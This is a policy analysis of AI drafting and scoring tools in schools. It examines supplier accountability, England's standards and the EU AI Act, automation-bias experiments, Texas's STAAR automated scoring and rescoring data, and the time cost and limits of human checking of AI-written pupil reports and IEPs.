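Supporters of a ban can accept some evasion, because a ban also changes what a head may expect of her staff. She can't plan on a chatbot cutting the time for each report to five minutes, and a teacher who doesn't want to use one can cite the policy. Limits on decisions are easier to enforce than limits on drafting. A district usually buys placement software under a contract, and someone can inspect its logs, whereas a school has no access to a conversation on a teacher's phone. Hidden use is therefore a much stronger objection to Victoria's rule than to Oklahoma's.

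A more serious drawback of excluding AI is the loss of its help. Councils in England often miss the 20-week deadline for producing an EHCP, and a child may go without extra support while the family waits. De Coverley and Hirschmann cite a government-funded project in which three councils explored AI for these plans in 2018–19. Its final report estimated savings of about 25% in cost or time, worth more than £60 million a year nationally. One supplier claims to save over six hours on each plan. In the English training module, a college vice principal reports that software that gathers records from students' previous schools saves about an hour for each student who needs access arrangements.

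These figures come from people who developed, sell or use the tools, and checking each sentence about provision against its source would use up some of the time saved. But even half the savings would matter to a family that has waited eight months.

A narrower rule would keep much of this help by letting software find each recommendation in a psychologist's report and link it to its source, then having a qualified person write the sentences about provision. De Coverley and Hirschmann describe the software's part as already possible. Plant, Leonard and Coleman, in *Use AI for workload, not pedagogy*, propose a similar division for teachers of pupils with special needs. The two tasks aren't entirely separate, since choosing which of a report's 12 recommendations to use already involves judgement. The person who writes the provision should therefore read the whole report, not just the extracts.

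Critics also point out that people make mistakes. A teacher may mark the same essay differently on Monday morning and Friday night. The European Commission describes a tool that detects such inconsistency, for example when an instructor who has always graded an assignment generously suddenly gives low grades to a group who did it the same way. A human assessor then investigates. Even someone who firmly believes that some decisions should be left to people can welcome this tool, because the teacher decides first and the AI checks the grades afterwards.

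The objection becomes much stronger if software places pupils better than panels do. Keeping the decision with people would then put some children in unsuitable classes, and it isn't obvious that their parents would prefer a worse decision from a person. Supporters can reply that a teacher's mistakes affect her own pupils, while a fault in shared software can affect every school that uses it. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to standardise grades after the government had cancelled exams. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the results within days. The case doesn't clearly favour people, though, because the teachers' grades were much higher than those of earlier years.

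People who support a ban because AI makes errors should want its decisions compared with those of human panels. A district could have panels record their placement decisions before seeing the software's, then track the pupils on whom the two disagreed. If the software clearly did better for one kind of placement, its errors would no longer be a reason to ban it there. The comparison would take years and would have to use groups of similar pupils, because nobody can find out how a pupil would have done in a different class.

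## The view that suppliers and governments should carry more of the burden

Supporters of a fourth view want to move much of the work of checking AI from schools to suppliers and governments, because a school sees only a small share of a tool's errors and can't repair the tool when it finds one. A company that sells placement software, for example, could compare the software's recommendations with panels' decisions in every district that buys it, much faster than one district could alone, and a ministry could make the company publish the results.

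### What a single school can't find out

*Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026), a report for the US news service Stateline, quotes Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that suppliers always know more than districts do. This is plausible partly because suppliers can test a tool on many more cases. Suppose a tool invents a detail in one pupil report out of 100. A teacher who tries it on 30 reports before the school buys it has a 74% chance of seeing no invented details (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and would then reasonably conclude that it is reliable. A supplier that ran the tool on 5,000 made-up pupil records would find about 50 invented details, enough to look for a cause.

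Suppliers don't automatically know their failure rates. A company may see how often teachers edit its drafts, but a false comment that a teacher accepts unchanged looks like a success. The company can learn the real rate only by running tests in which it already knows the right answers. So a duty to disclose error rates wouldn't achieve much without a duty to measure them.

Separate vetting by every school is also wasteful. Teachmate (2026), a British company with an AI platform for teachers, says that 2,300 schools use it. If each school spent six hours vetting the platform, the total would be 13,800 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and none of them would have tested it thoroughly. Districts also differ in their capacity to vet tools. Education Week (2026) describes a conference panel on managing AI tools that included leaders from a Wisconsin district with 1,000 pupils and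 a Florida district with 206,000. The Florida district has more than 300,000 possible users for its approved generative AI tools, so it can justify specialist staff that the Wisconsin district presumably can't.

### What would shift the burden

Published error rates would help most before a purchase, provided that suppliers say what they counted. If 2% of the claims a tool makes about pupils are false, its supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. But if each comment contains seven claims, as the invented comment on Maya did, and errors are independent, about 13% of comments would include at least one false claim (1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.13). In a class of 28, three or four families would get such a comment.

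An average can also hide a group of pupils for whom the tool works badly. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a teacher who was trying out an AI tool and noticed that it unfairly penalised or misread pupils who were still learning English. If such pupils make up a tenth of a school, and a tool wrongly scores 20% of their essays and 4% of everyone else's, the overall error rate is 5.6%, and a head who sees only that figure has no reason to worry about those pupils.

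Better design could prevent some errors and make others easier to catch. A tool can link each statement to the record behind it and leave a field blank when it has no evidence, similar to how the tool in Mesquite flags missing information. For Maya, it would link the homework claim to the homework record and write nothing about who led her group. The teacher would still have to open the links, because the ones in Alaska worked but led to articles on other subjects.

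Automatic logs would record what a tool produced without relying on a busy teacher to save it. Suppliers would also have a duty to report faults. If a school in Leeds found that a tool sometimes puts one child's details in another child's report, the supplier would have to warn every other school that uses it.

Contracts could also move some of the cost to suppliers through warranties, which are promises about the product, and indemnities, which are promises to cover the buyer's losses if something specified goes wrong. For example, a supplier could promise that its tool will never cite a document it hasn't retrieved, and agree to pay for rechecking the affected plans if it does. No sensible supplier will promise that everything its tool writes is true.

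Finally, a government could test tools centrally and let schools buy only from an approved list.

### England's standards for suppliers

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets national standards in England for suppliers on the safety of generative AI products for schools and colleges. The department published it on 22 January 2025 and revised it on 19 January 2026. According to the department, the first version described the outcomes it wanted without prescribing how suppliers should reach them.

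Under the current version, suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools can do and should support any claim with "robust and transparent evidence". They should test products with a realistic range of users and uses, test new versions for safety before release, and make sure products consistently perform as intended. The Department for Education also expects a risk assessment for every product and a formal complaints process for safety problems. These expectations apply to tools for teachers as well as pupils, and the department lists report generation and communication with parents among the intended uses.

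None of these standards sets a maximum error rate or requires suppliers to publish their error rates. The department comes closest to a rule on false statements in the section on manipulation, where it says products should not mislead users or portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". A chatbot that presents an invented study as real arguably does both, though the department was probably thinking more of flattery and pressure.

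The standard on records is less useful for school documents. Products should log prompts and responses, but the department applies this only to tools that pupils use, mainly so that staff can spot harmful content. A tool that drafts pupils' reports for teachers could keep no log and still meet the standards. Teachmate points out that the filtering standards don't apply to it either, because its users are teachers, though it says it filters output anyway, partly for accuracy.

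The standards are guidance, so a supplier doesn't break the law simply by ignoring them, although they refer to data protection and other laws that it must follow. When the revised standards came out, Davies, who works on public involvement in decisions about data, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet them (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026). A school can make the standards binding on its own supplier by writing them into the contract. The law firm Stone King, in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, stresses that buyers should understand a product's purpose, testing and risk assessment.

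The government has moved slowly towards stronger oversight of classroom technology. During a debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, ministers rejected amendments that would have set clear standards for it. They offered only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools, according to the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation (*UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*). In November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said that schools wanted assurance about the products they buy and that a code of practice was on its way (*Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister*, Tes, 2026).

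A week later the department opened a consultation on a certification scheme that it would run itself. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that ministers may legally require suppliers to take part if too few join. The scheme would cover AI tutors, platforms for special needs and schools' pupil record systems, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). If officials base the certificate on the 2026 standards without adding an accuracy test, a certified tool could still invent a citation.

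The EDDS Institute told Parliament that existing certification and procurement schemes rely heavily on documents that suppliers provide, with little independent verification of how systems behave. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), offers a better precedent. It audited 28 education technology suppliers, with their consent, and made 596 recommendations, 98% of which the suppliers accepted and put in place. The audits covered pupils' data rather than the accuracy of what the products wrote, but they show that a regulator can get a supplier to fix a fault for every school that uses its product.

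### What the EU AI Act requires of providers

The EU AI Act places binding duties on providers, roughly the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name. For high-risk uses such as student placement, FE News' *The EU AI Act* summarises these duties as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

The Act also comes close to requiring published error rates. A provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for the system. The system must record events automatically. After selling it, the provider must keep monitoring how it performs, correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply, and report serious incidents to the authorities, though a single wrong grade probably wouldn't count as one.

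Providers of most AI systems used in education assess their own compliance without an outside body, so the EDDS Institute's complaint about unverified documents could apply here too. The duties also cover a fairly narrow set of tools. According to FE News, for example, the Act would not ordinarily treat software that organises application files or translates documents as high-risk. The duties on providers of marking and placement software, like those on schools, begin only in December 2027.

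### How US districts vet tools

US districts do most of this work themselves. Allentown, a large urban district in Pennsylvania, reviews AI programs in two phases and refuses to compromise on pupils' safety and data security. Its superintendent, Carol Birks, told Sequeira that the district had built the capacity to carry out these reviews but would welcome guidance from the state, because the burden falls entirely on individual districts.

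Reading scores in Sumner County, Tennessee's middle schools had stopped rising, so the district tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool that gives pupils immediate feedback. It used the tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, which let it compare classes with and without the tool. Sequeira reports that the district kept using Coursemojo but gives no results. A trial like this can show whether a tool is useful to teachers, but five days in one classroom would reveal only its most common errors.

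Even careful districts can't vet every tool this way. A report by Instructure, which makes learning software, found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. Chicago takes the blunter approach of blocking unapproved AI products from its network.

The contract terms that Sequeira documents mostly protect data. Allentown's suppliers must agree that chat logs and other user data belong exclusively to the district, and state that they won't sell pupils' data or use it to train AI models. New York City also bans training on pupils' data, and requires suppliers to disclose what their AI tools can do. Owning the logs could help Allentown trace a false sentence, but none of these terms requires a supplier to pay for such errors.

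In California, suppliers sign a common privacy agreement and districts look them up in a shared database, which spares districts some of the negotiation. Sue Thotz of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, thinks this saves some work for districts that are already stretched. The agreement covers privacy, but a group of districts could add a clause on fabricated references, and a supplier would find it harder to refuse the whole group than to refuse Allentown alone.

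### What suppliers agree to answer for

Suppliers' terms tend to make users responsible for checking output. In the terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI warned that output might be inaccurate and required users to evaluate it before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. It barred them from relying on output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including educational decisions. For US users, OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Institutions sign separate agreements, which may be more generous.

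In the invented Millbrook proposal, the chatbot overstated the yearly saving from closing the school by $470,000. If the author had used a $20-a-month personal subscription, the district could recover at most $240 under terms like OpenAI's, and the claim would probably fail anyway because she was supposed to check the figure.

Suppliers accept some liability when they can estimate and limit the risk. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output and pay any resulting damages, as long as the customers used the product's built-in safeguards. The promise doesn't cover false statements, but it suggests that an indemnity for a narrow kind of error, such as a fabricated reference, is commercially possible.

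An indemnity also protects a school district only as far as the supplier can pay. The Los Angeles district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later went bankrupt, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud. An indemnity from AllHere would have been of little use to the district by then.

### Objections to moving the burden

However much a supplier tests its product, it can't check facts it has never had about a pupil or district. OpenAI, for example, can't know that Samir took his spring test the day after leaving hospital, that Maya's friends stopped sitting with her, or which bus timetable a district used.

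General chatbots create a second difficulty because people can use them for anything. A company that sells a tool for drafting pupils' reports can test it for that task, but the maker of ChatGPT can't test every use a planning officer might think of. The EU AI Act partly addresses this. A school that turns a general chatbot into a marking system may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. That seems fair when a ministry builds a marking service, but harsh when a teacher at a village school pastes in 20 essays.

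Liability also costs money, so a supplier that expects claims will raise its prices or buy insurance, and a small company may leave the market while Google and Microsoft stay. If a school then loses its specialist tool, some teachers will go back to a consumer chatbot that has less information about their pupils and comes with weaker terms. This is a good argument against making suppliers liable for every false sentence, but a much weaker one against making them measure and publish their error rates, which costs little per school when thousands of schools share the product.

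Suppliers might also respond to liability by making their tools less useful. A tool can avoid writing false sentences by leaving fields blank, but teachers then have to fill them in. A published error rate should therefore come with the share of fields left blank.

Government approval of a tool may also make teachers less careful. They may stop checking its statements against the records behind them, even though the approval covered only the product's safety.

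### Which errors each party can prevent

Most errors in school documents need something from both parties, but the division of work differs from one error to another.

| Error | What the supplier can do | What only the school can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricated reference | Stop the tool from citing anything it has not retrieved | Read the source and decide whether it supports the plan |
| An invented detail about a pupil | Leave the field blank when no record supports a statement | Fill the gap from what the teacher has seen |
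| Another child's details in a report | Keep pupils' records separate within the tool | Make sure staff don't paste in old reports |
| A wrong figure | Link the figure to the record and show the record's date | Keep the record correct and choose the right figure |
| "45 minutes" of therapy reworded as "regular" therapy | Flag any number that disappears from the text | Decide what the child needs and put it in the plan |
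| Scores that are too low for pupils learning English | Test each group separately and correct the model | Re-mark a sample and report the pattern |
| A fact that nobody recorded | Ask the teacher whether anything is missing | Remember it and add it |

Fabricated references are the errors that suppliers can do most to prevent, and one software change could remove many of them from thousands of schools at once. Suppliers have the least control over missing facts that nobody recorded. If the teacher who supplies those facts also has to check everything else, each error the supplier prevents gives her a little more time to think about the child.

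## Whether human checkers find the errors, and what checking costs in time

However well a supplier designs its tool, someone at the school still has to find the remaining errors. All four views depend on this checking to some degree, so it matters how many errors checkers find and how long it takes them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Much of the early research on automation bias used simulated aircraft. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a flight display. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its instructions when the gauges showed it was wrong.

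By contrast, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in a school setting in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They asked people in the Netherlands to make a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. Each participant received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first study, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two further studies, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

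The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits.

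These results are encouraging, but they cover only part of what a school needs to know. The comparison was with a human expert, so participants could have trusted both too much and still shown no automation bias. They also had the contradictory evidence in front of them. Maya's homework record is in another system, which her teacher will open only if she doubts the claim or routinely checks every claim. The Dutch studies tested whether people take contrary evidence seriously once they have it, which is easier than looking for it 28 times on a Sunday evening.

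The finding about stereotypes may matter more for pupil reports than the one about automation. If people more readily accept statements that fit what they already believe, checkers will miss errors that match their view of a pupil more often than other errors. A teacher might question a false claim that a quiet girl "led her group" but accept a false claim that a boy with a reputation for disruption "sometimes distracts others".

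Researchers at the University of Washington found people less resistant to bad advice in a hiring experiment. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three candidates to interview from five, four of whom were equally qualified. They made one choice without an AI recommendation and others with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to mirror the bias. Unlike in the Dutch studies, nothing participants saw clearly contradicted the recommendation, since the four candidates were equally good. A teacher is in a similar position when an AI-written comment is plausible and she remembers nothing specific that contradicts it.

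None of these experiments asked anyone to check a generated paragraph claim by claim, so they can't give a detection rate for school reports, but they do give some idea of what helps. In the hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal their unconscious associations. In a later flight study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This directly supports the signature rule, at least for people who have the gauges in front of them.

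*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The result for crews is a concern for districts that rely on a second reader to catch what the first one missed.

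Ben Green of the University of Michigan is more pessimistic about human oversight in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that prescribe it and concluded that people cannot do the overseeing these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and later lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that Green blames the policy for creating it.

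Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that their planned oversight will work, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. Under this proposal, a ministry that tells teachers always to check a chatbot's output would first have to find out what share of false claims teachers catch when they check. It could do so at little expense by putting known errors into 50 invented reports, giving teachers the matching records and counting how many they find.

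Green's first criticism applies less strongly to generated text than to scores and predictions, because a checker can look up an enrolment figure but not whether a student will drop out. His more practical complaint applies to both. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. He was talking about Google's spam protection, but a teacher with 150 reports to check would face a similar problem.

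### How Texas divides scoring between people and a computer

Texas has the best-documented attempt to reserve human checking for the answers that most need it. The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) can affect whether a pupil graduates and how the state rates a school. A redesign added many more questions that pupils answer in their own words. Each reading test in spring 2024 had two short written answers and an essay.

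The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency (TEA) built the state's scoring engine, which is not a chatbot, using 3,000 answers that had been through two rounds of human scoring, and that the engine learned from them to give the scores people would have given. The agency retrains it on new human scores for each test, but it doesn't learn from one pupil's answer to the next.

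Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the scoring engine first scores every English answer, and people then score at least a quarter of them. If a person has scored an answer, the person's score stands. People score all the Spanish tests.

The Texas Education Agency's technical report on the spring 2024 reading tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, describes three routes by which answers reach a person. About 10% go at random, to monitor the scoring engine. Others go because they are unusual, for example in using words absent from the answers the engine learned from. The largest group goes because the engine's confidence score was low.

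Confidence is a statistical estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match a human's. The agency ranks the answers to each question by this estimate and sends the lowest tenth to people. It does this once with the initial engine and again after retraining, so about 16% of answers went to people because of low confidence. The cut-off is a rank, so it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. If the engine did badly on a hard question, the agency would still send only roughly the lowest tenth from each round.

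The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence theirs. A teacher who reads a finished draft report can be influenced by what the draft says.

Altogether, the engine alone produced 71.8% of the 9.7 million final scores on the spring 2024 reading tests, and people produced 28.2%.

### Why confident errors get through

The confidence ranking finds answers that are hard to score. On the short questions, the engine gave exactly the same score as a human for 87.1% of the random sample but 72.5% of the low-confidence answers. Pairs of human scorers also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers (78.9%) than on the random sample (84.8%).

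But most of the large disagreements were in essays that the confidence rule would not have flagged. Scorers give each essay up to six points for its ideas. In the random sample of eighth-grade essays, the engine's and the human's scores for ideas differed by two or more points in 7.9% of essays, or 79 out of 1,000. About 200 of those 1,000 essays would have had low confidence, and large gaps occurred in 11.6% of such essays, or about 23. The other 56 large gaps, roughly 70% of the total, were in essays outside the low-confidence group. The same calculation puts more than half of the large gaps outside that group in every grade.

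The random check sends people only about one in ten of the essays that the engine scored wrongly but with high confidence. The agency uses the check to measure how often the engine and people disagree, and uses the human scores to improve the engine. The check doesn't correct wrong scores on essays outside the sample, unless the retrained engine happens to score them differently.

Some answers skip human scoring by design. The engine automatically gives a zero to answers that are blank, have eight words or fewer, mostly copy the passage, or are refusals such as "I don't know". In spring 2024 these rules applied to about 10% of essays overall and nearly 16% in third grade. Most of those zeros are probably right, but nobody checks them unless someone asks for a rescore.

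The engine's confidence also can't reveal a mistake it shares with the human scorers, because it only estimates the engine's agreement with those scorers. If scorers tend to undervalue good but unusual arguments, the engine will learn to undervalue them too, and with high confidence.

### What the rescoring figures can't show

Schools and parents who doubt a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a San Antonio television station's reprint of a Texas Tribune story, reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

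That is about 21% of the requests. Districts chose which tests to send, so this doesn't show that 21% of all STAAR essays had the wrong score. Districts have to pay for a rescore that changes nothing, so they look for tests whose scores are likely to rise, or where a rise would lift the pupil to a higher performance level. The results vary widely with how they choose. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that the Somerset district sent four tests and got three increases. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent 597 and got 144 changes, or 24%, but the figure was 29% for grades three to eight and only 8% for the high-school English tests. Northside sent 60, and three reached a higher performance level. Northside's count isn't comparable with the others, since a score can rise without moving the pupil up a level.

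The state prefers to cite a different figure, that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers. This could understate the errors, because most answers never had a second reading.

Both figures also leave out scores that were too high, because the agency doesn't allow a review to lower a score (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). This rule benefits pupils, but it makes ordinary disagreement between readers look like error. In the spring 2024 random sample, two human scorers gave an essay the same rating for ideas between 60% and 69% of the time, depending on the grade. Suppose they agree 64% of the time, and the second reader is as likely to go higher as lower. If the state reread a random set of essays and kept only the increases, it would raise 18% of the ratings, even if the first readers were just as good as the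 second. The comparison is rough because the real rescoring process combines two ratings from each of two readers, but 18% is not far from 21%.

In July 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had sued over the test. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a computer and a human agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". A TEA official told the superintendent of one small district much the same, and added that scores first given by people had changed too.

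In 2025 the Dallas school district sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Ordinary disagreement is a poor explanation for increases that large, because two careful readers might easily differ by a point but shouldn't often differ by four. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. The published figures don't show how many of these essays the engine had scored. Still, the district could see a pattern across the grade that nobody could have seen in a single essay.

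The share of rescoring requests that succeeded fell from about 29% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. This doesn't show that first scores became more accurate, because the state had begun rescoring some tests before districts could submit them. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically rescored essays when the pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level. This affected 23% of Northside's reading tests in grades three to eight. Somerset found that the state had already rescored most of the answers its schools had picked out. One district responded by submitting the tests of pupils who were two points short of the next level.

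Of the 13,300 scores that went up, a computer had given 58% and a person 42%. People have used this split more than any other figure, but it is the least informative, because a computer that scores most of the answers will probably make most of the mistakes even if it is the better scorer. The Blaze's *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026) presents the two percentages as the shares of errors that came from AI and from humans.

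If the engine still produced about 72% of scores in 2026, as it did in spring 2024, human scores were nearly twice as likely as the engine's to be raised: (42 ÷ 28.2) ÷ (58 ÷ 71.8) ≈ 1.8. The state gives people the answers that are hardest to score, so this wouldn't show that they are worse at scoring. The engine's share may also have changed, since the latest study of automated scoring on the Texas Education Agency's list covers spring 2024.

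Comparing computer and human scoring requires at least knowing how many of the submitted tests each had scored first. If the computer had scored 70% of the 64,489, then 17% of its scores went up, compared with 29% of the human scores. If it had scored only 40%, the figures would be 30% and 14%, reversing the conclusion. A fair comparison would also need answers of similar difficulty that nobody had picked because they looked wrong.

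A separate review in 2026 helped about twice as many pupils as the requests did. It covered reading questions that ask for just a word, number or phrase, where a fixed set of rules, not the engine, decides which answers count. Content experts looked for answers that the rules had wrongly rejected, such as "ferst" for "first". Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 pupils gained credit, or 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed. Nobody had to guess which pupils to submit, because a corrected rule applies to everyone who typed the same answer.

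Having people score every essay would eliminate confident machine errors, but not human ones. The TEA estimates it would need four to five times as many human scorers and an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took a reading test in 2026. That seems a small amount for a test that can decide whether someone graduates, but the state would also have to hire the scorers. It used about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, before it introduced the engine, and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The agency also says results would arrive later, which matters to pupils waiting to hear whether they need a remedial class.

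### How many errors a checker leaves behind

Even a fairly good checker lets some errors through. In a hypothetical example, a school uses AI to draft 300 pupil reports with five factual claims each, for a total of 1,500 claims. If 2% are false, the drafts contain 30 errors. A checker who finds 70% of them removes 21 and leaves nine.

Those nine errors are 0.6% of the claims, so the head could reasonably call the reports more than 99% accurate, but the errors could affect nine families. Since 49 of every 50 claims are true, most of the checker's work is confirming correct claims, and it is hard to stay suspicious while doing that.

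A second checker who worked independently and also found 70% would reduce the nine remaining errors to 2.7 on average. But people in the same school often miss the same things. Suppose six of the original 30 errors concern matters for which the school has no record, such as who led a group project, so neither checker can find them. The first checker then found 21 of the other 24 errors, or 87.5%. A second checker who is just as good would find, on average, about 2.6 of the three findable errors that remain, instead of 6.3 of the nine, and leave about 6.4 errors in total.

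The flight crews in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, because both members watched the same display with the same aid. A second checker helps more if she knows something the first does not. The teacher who ran the water project could say at once that Maya drew the graphs, while another manager with the same spreadsheet could not. A school might also give the second checker the records and, before showing her the report, ask what she expects it to contain.

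These numbers depend heavily on the 70% detection rate, and very few schools will know their own rate. A school that assumes its teachers find 95% of errors would expect one or two to remain. If they find only half, 15 will remain.

### What checking costs in time

The time AI saves on a document is the time needed to write it without AI, minus the time spent on prompting and checking and the average time spent on correction. That average includes documents that need no correction.

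Suppose a teacher needs 12 minutes to write a report herself. With AI, she spends two minutes writing the prompt and five checking the draft's five claims, at one minute each. If one draft in ten needs correcting and each correction takes 12 minutes, corrections add an average of 1.2 minutes per report. She therefore saves an average of 12 − 2 − 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 minutes per report.

Without the checks, the saving would appear to be ten minutes a report, or 50 hours over 300 reports. Checking takes 25 of those hours and correction takes six, which leaves 19. If checking took more than 8.8 minutes a report, the teachers would save time by writing the reports themselves. A head should therefore be careful with a survey in which staff report large savings, because those who save the most time may be the ones who don't check.

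A full second check would take another 25 hours, which is more than the total time saved. In the example with shared blind spots, it would remove fewer than three errors and take over nine hours for each one. The school would benefit more from a second check limited to the claims that could hurt a pupil most, such as an explanation of why she is falling behind.

If each of the nine remaining errors leads to an hour of phone calls, meetings and rewriting, the time saved drops from 19 hours to ten. The formula doesn't include the harm to a child whose parents act on a false statement.

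Mesquite's teachers reported a much larger saving over 11 months, from up to three hours for each IEP to about 45 minutes. But this compares the longest time a plan took before with the average time now. According to Peetz Stephens's headline, preparation time halved, which would mean the earlier average was about an hour and a half. The average saving would then be about 45 minutes a plan, which is still substantial but only a third of the two and a quarter hours that the first comparison suggests.

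The figures are also self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Part of the saving may come from having the records in one place rather than from generated text, because teachers presumably no longer have to open several district systems one by one. That would save time even if they wrote the whole plan themselves, and it would make checking faster too. It isn't clear how much of the 45 minutes teachers spend checking, or how many errors they find.

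Better evidence comes from measuring time and quality together, as Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida did in a 2025 study that Peetz Stephens describes. She found no significant difference in quality between IEPs produced with AI and those teachers wrote without it. The AI versions took significantly less time, including the time teachers spent reviewing and changing them. Coleman argues that even if the quality is only the same, teachers can spend the time they save with their pupils.

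This is the most favourable result for human checking so far, because the process included human review and still saved some time. But a small study can easily miss a moderate difference, so finding no significant difference does not show equal quality. A well-constructed IEP can also contain a false statement about the child. Someone rating a plan for clear, measurable goals may give it full marks without knowing that the child has already met one of them.

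### Sampling and automated checks

If checking everything takes too long, a school can check a sample. Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026), in *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn't*, recommend that a person score a sample of pupils' answers independently of the AI. If the two sets of scores don't agree closely, they say, the tool isn't ready to score. As in Texas, the person has to score the answers before seeing the AI's scores.

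Checking a sample is a good way to decide whether to keep using a tool, but a poor way to find individual errors. In the invented example, nine of the 300 reports might still contain a mistake after the first check. If the head rereads 30 reports chosen at random, she will find about one of the nine on average, and there is about a 38% chance that she will find none. She would need a much larger sample to learn whether the tool does worse for pupils who are still learning English, because only a few of the 30 reports would be about them.

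Sampling can also focus on the cases where an error would matter most. Texas's automatic rescoring picks pupils who are one point short of the next level, regardless of the engine's confidence in their scores. It can therefore catch a one-point error that changed the result, even in a score the engine gave with high confidence. The rule doesn't help a pupil whose essay wrongly lost four points and who ended up three short of passing. A school could similarly check every report for pupils who are about to move class, and a sample of the rest.

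Software can do some of the checking faster than people can. A program can search library catalogues for every title in a bibliography, compare the authors and dates, and test whether each link leads to the right work. Its accuracy doesn't drop towards the end of a long list. A program like this would probably have flagged most of the invented works in the four official documents with false sources before anyone signed them.

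The program would also flag some real references, because catalogues often omit municipal reports, conference papers and older books in smaller languages. A person therefore has to look at the flagged entries before deleting them. If the program raises too many false alarms, staff will start to dismiss its warnings without looking.

A more serious limit is that a catalogue can't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. A title search would not have caught the misreported paper in Alaska's corrected resolution, and it would also miss a false statement that has no citation. A language model can compare a sentence with the text of its source and will catch some of these errors, but it may misread the source just as the first model did. A person can check any mismatch it flags by going straight to the passage. When the sentence is part of the case for closing a school, someone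 still has to read the source even if the model flags nothing.

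## Whether a family or school can get an error put right

A false statement that gets past every checker does less lasting harm if the person it concerns can discover it, challenge it and have it corrected. If any of these steps is blocked, the error stays. Maya's parents may never suspect that she didn't lead her group, and a teacher who knows her own rating is wrong may have no way to prove it.

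### One sentence in a plan can bind a district or council

US law entitles a pupil with a disability to a "free appropriate public education". Her IEP describes how she is doing now, what she should achieve in a year, and which services she will get, how often and for how long. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County* (2017), the Supreme Court held that an IEP must be reasonably calculated to let the child make progress appropriate to her circumstances. A generic goal from a chatbot, such as "will improve reading comprehension", could fail that test because it would suit almost any child. A false statement can do more damage. If an AI-generated draft says a girl reads at a fourth-grade level when she reads at a second-grade level, her goals and services will be based on the wrong level.

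The school district is legally responsible for a child's individualized education program (IEP), whoever drafted it. Parents belong to the team that writes the IEP, but attending the meeting doesn't make them responsible for the result. The company that sold the AI tool has no duty to the child under special-education law.

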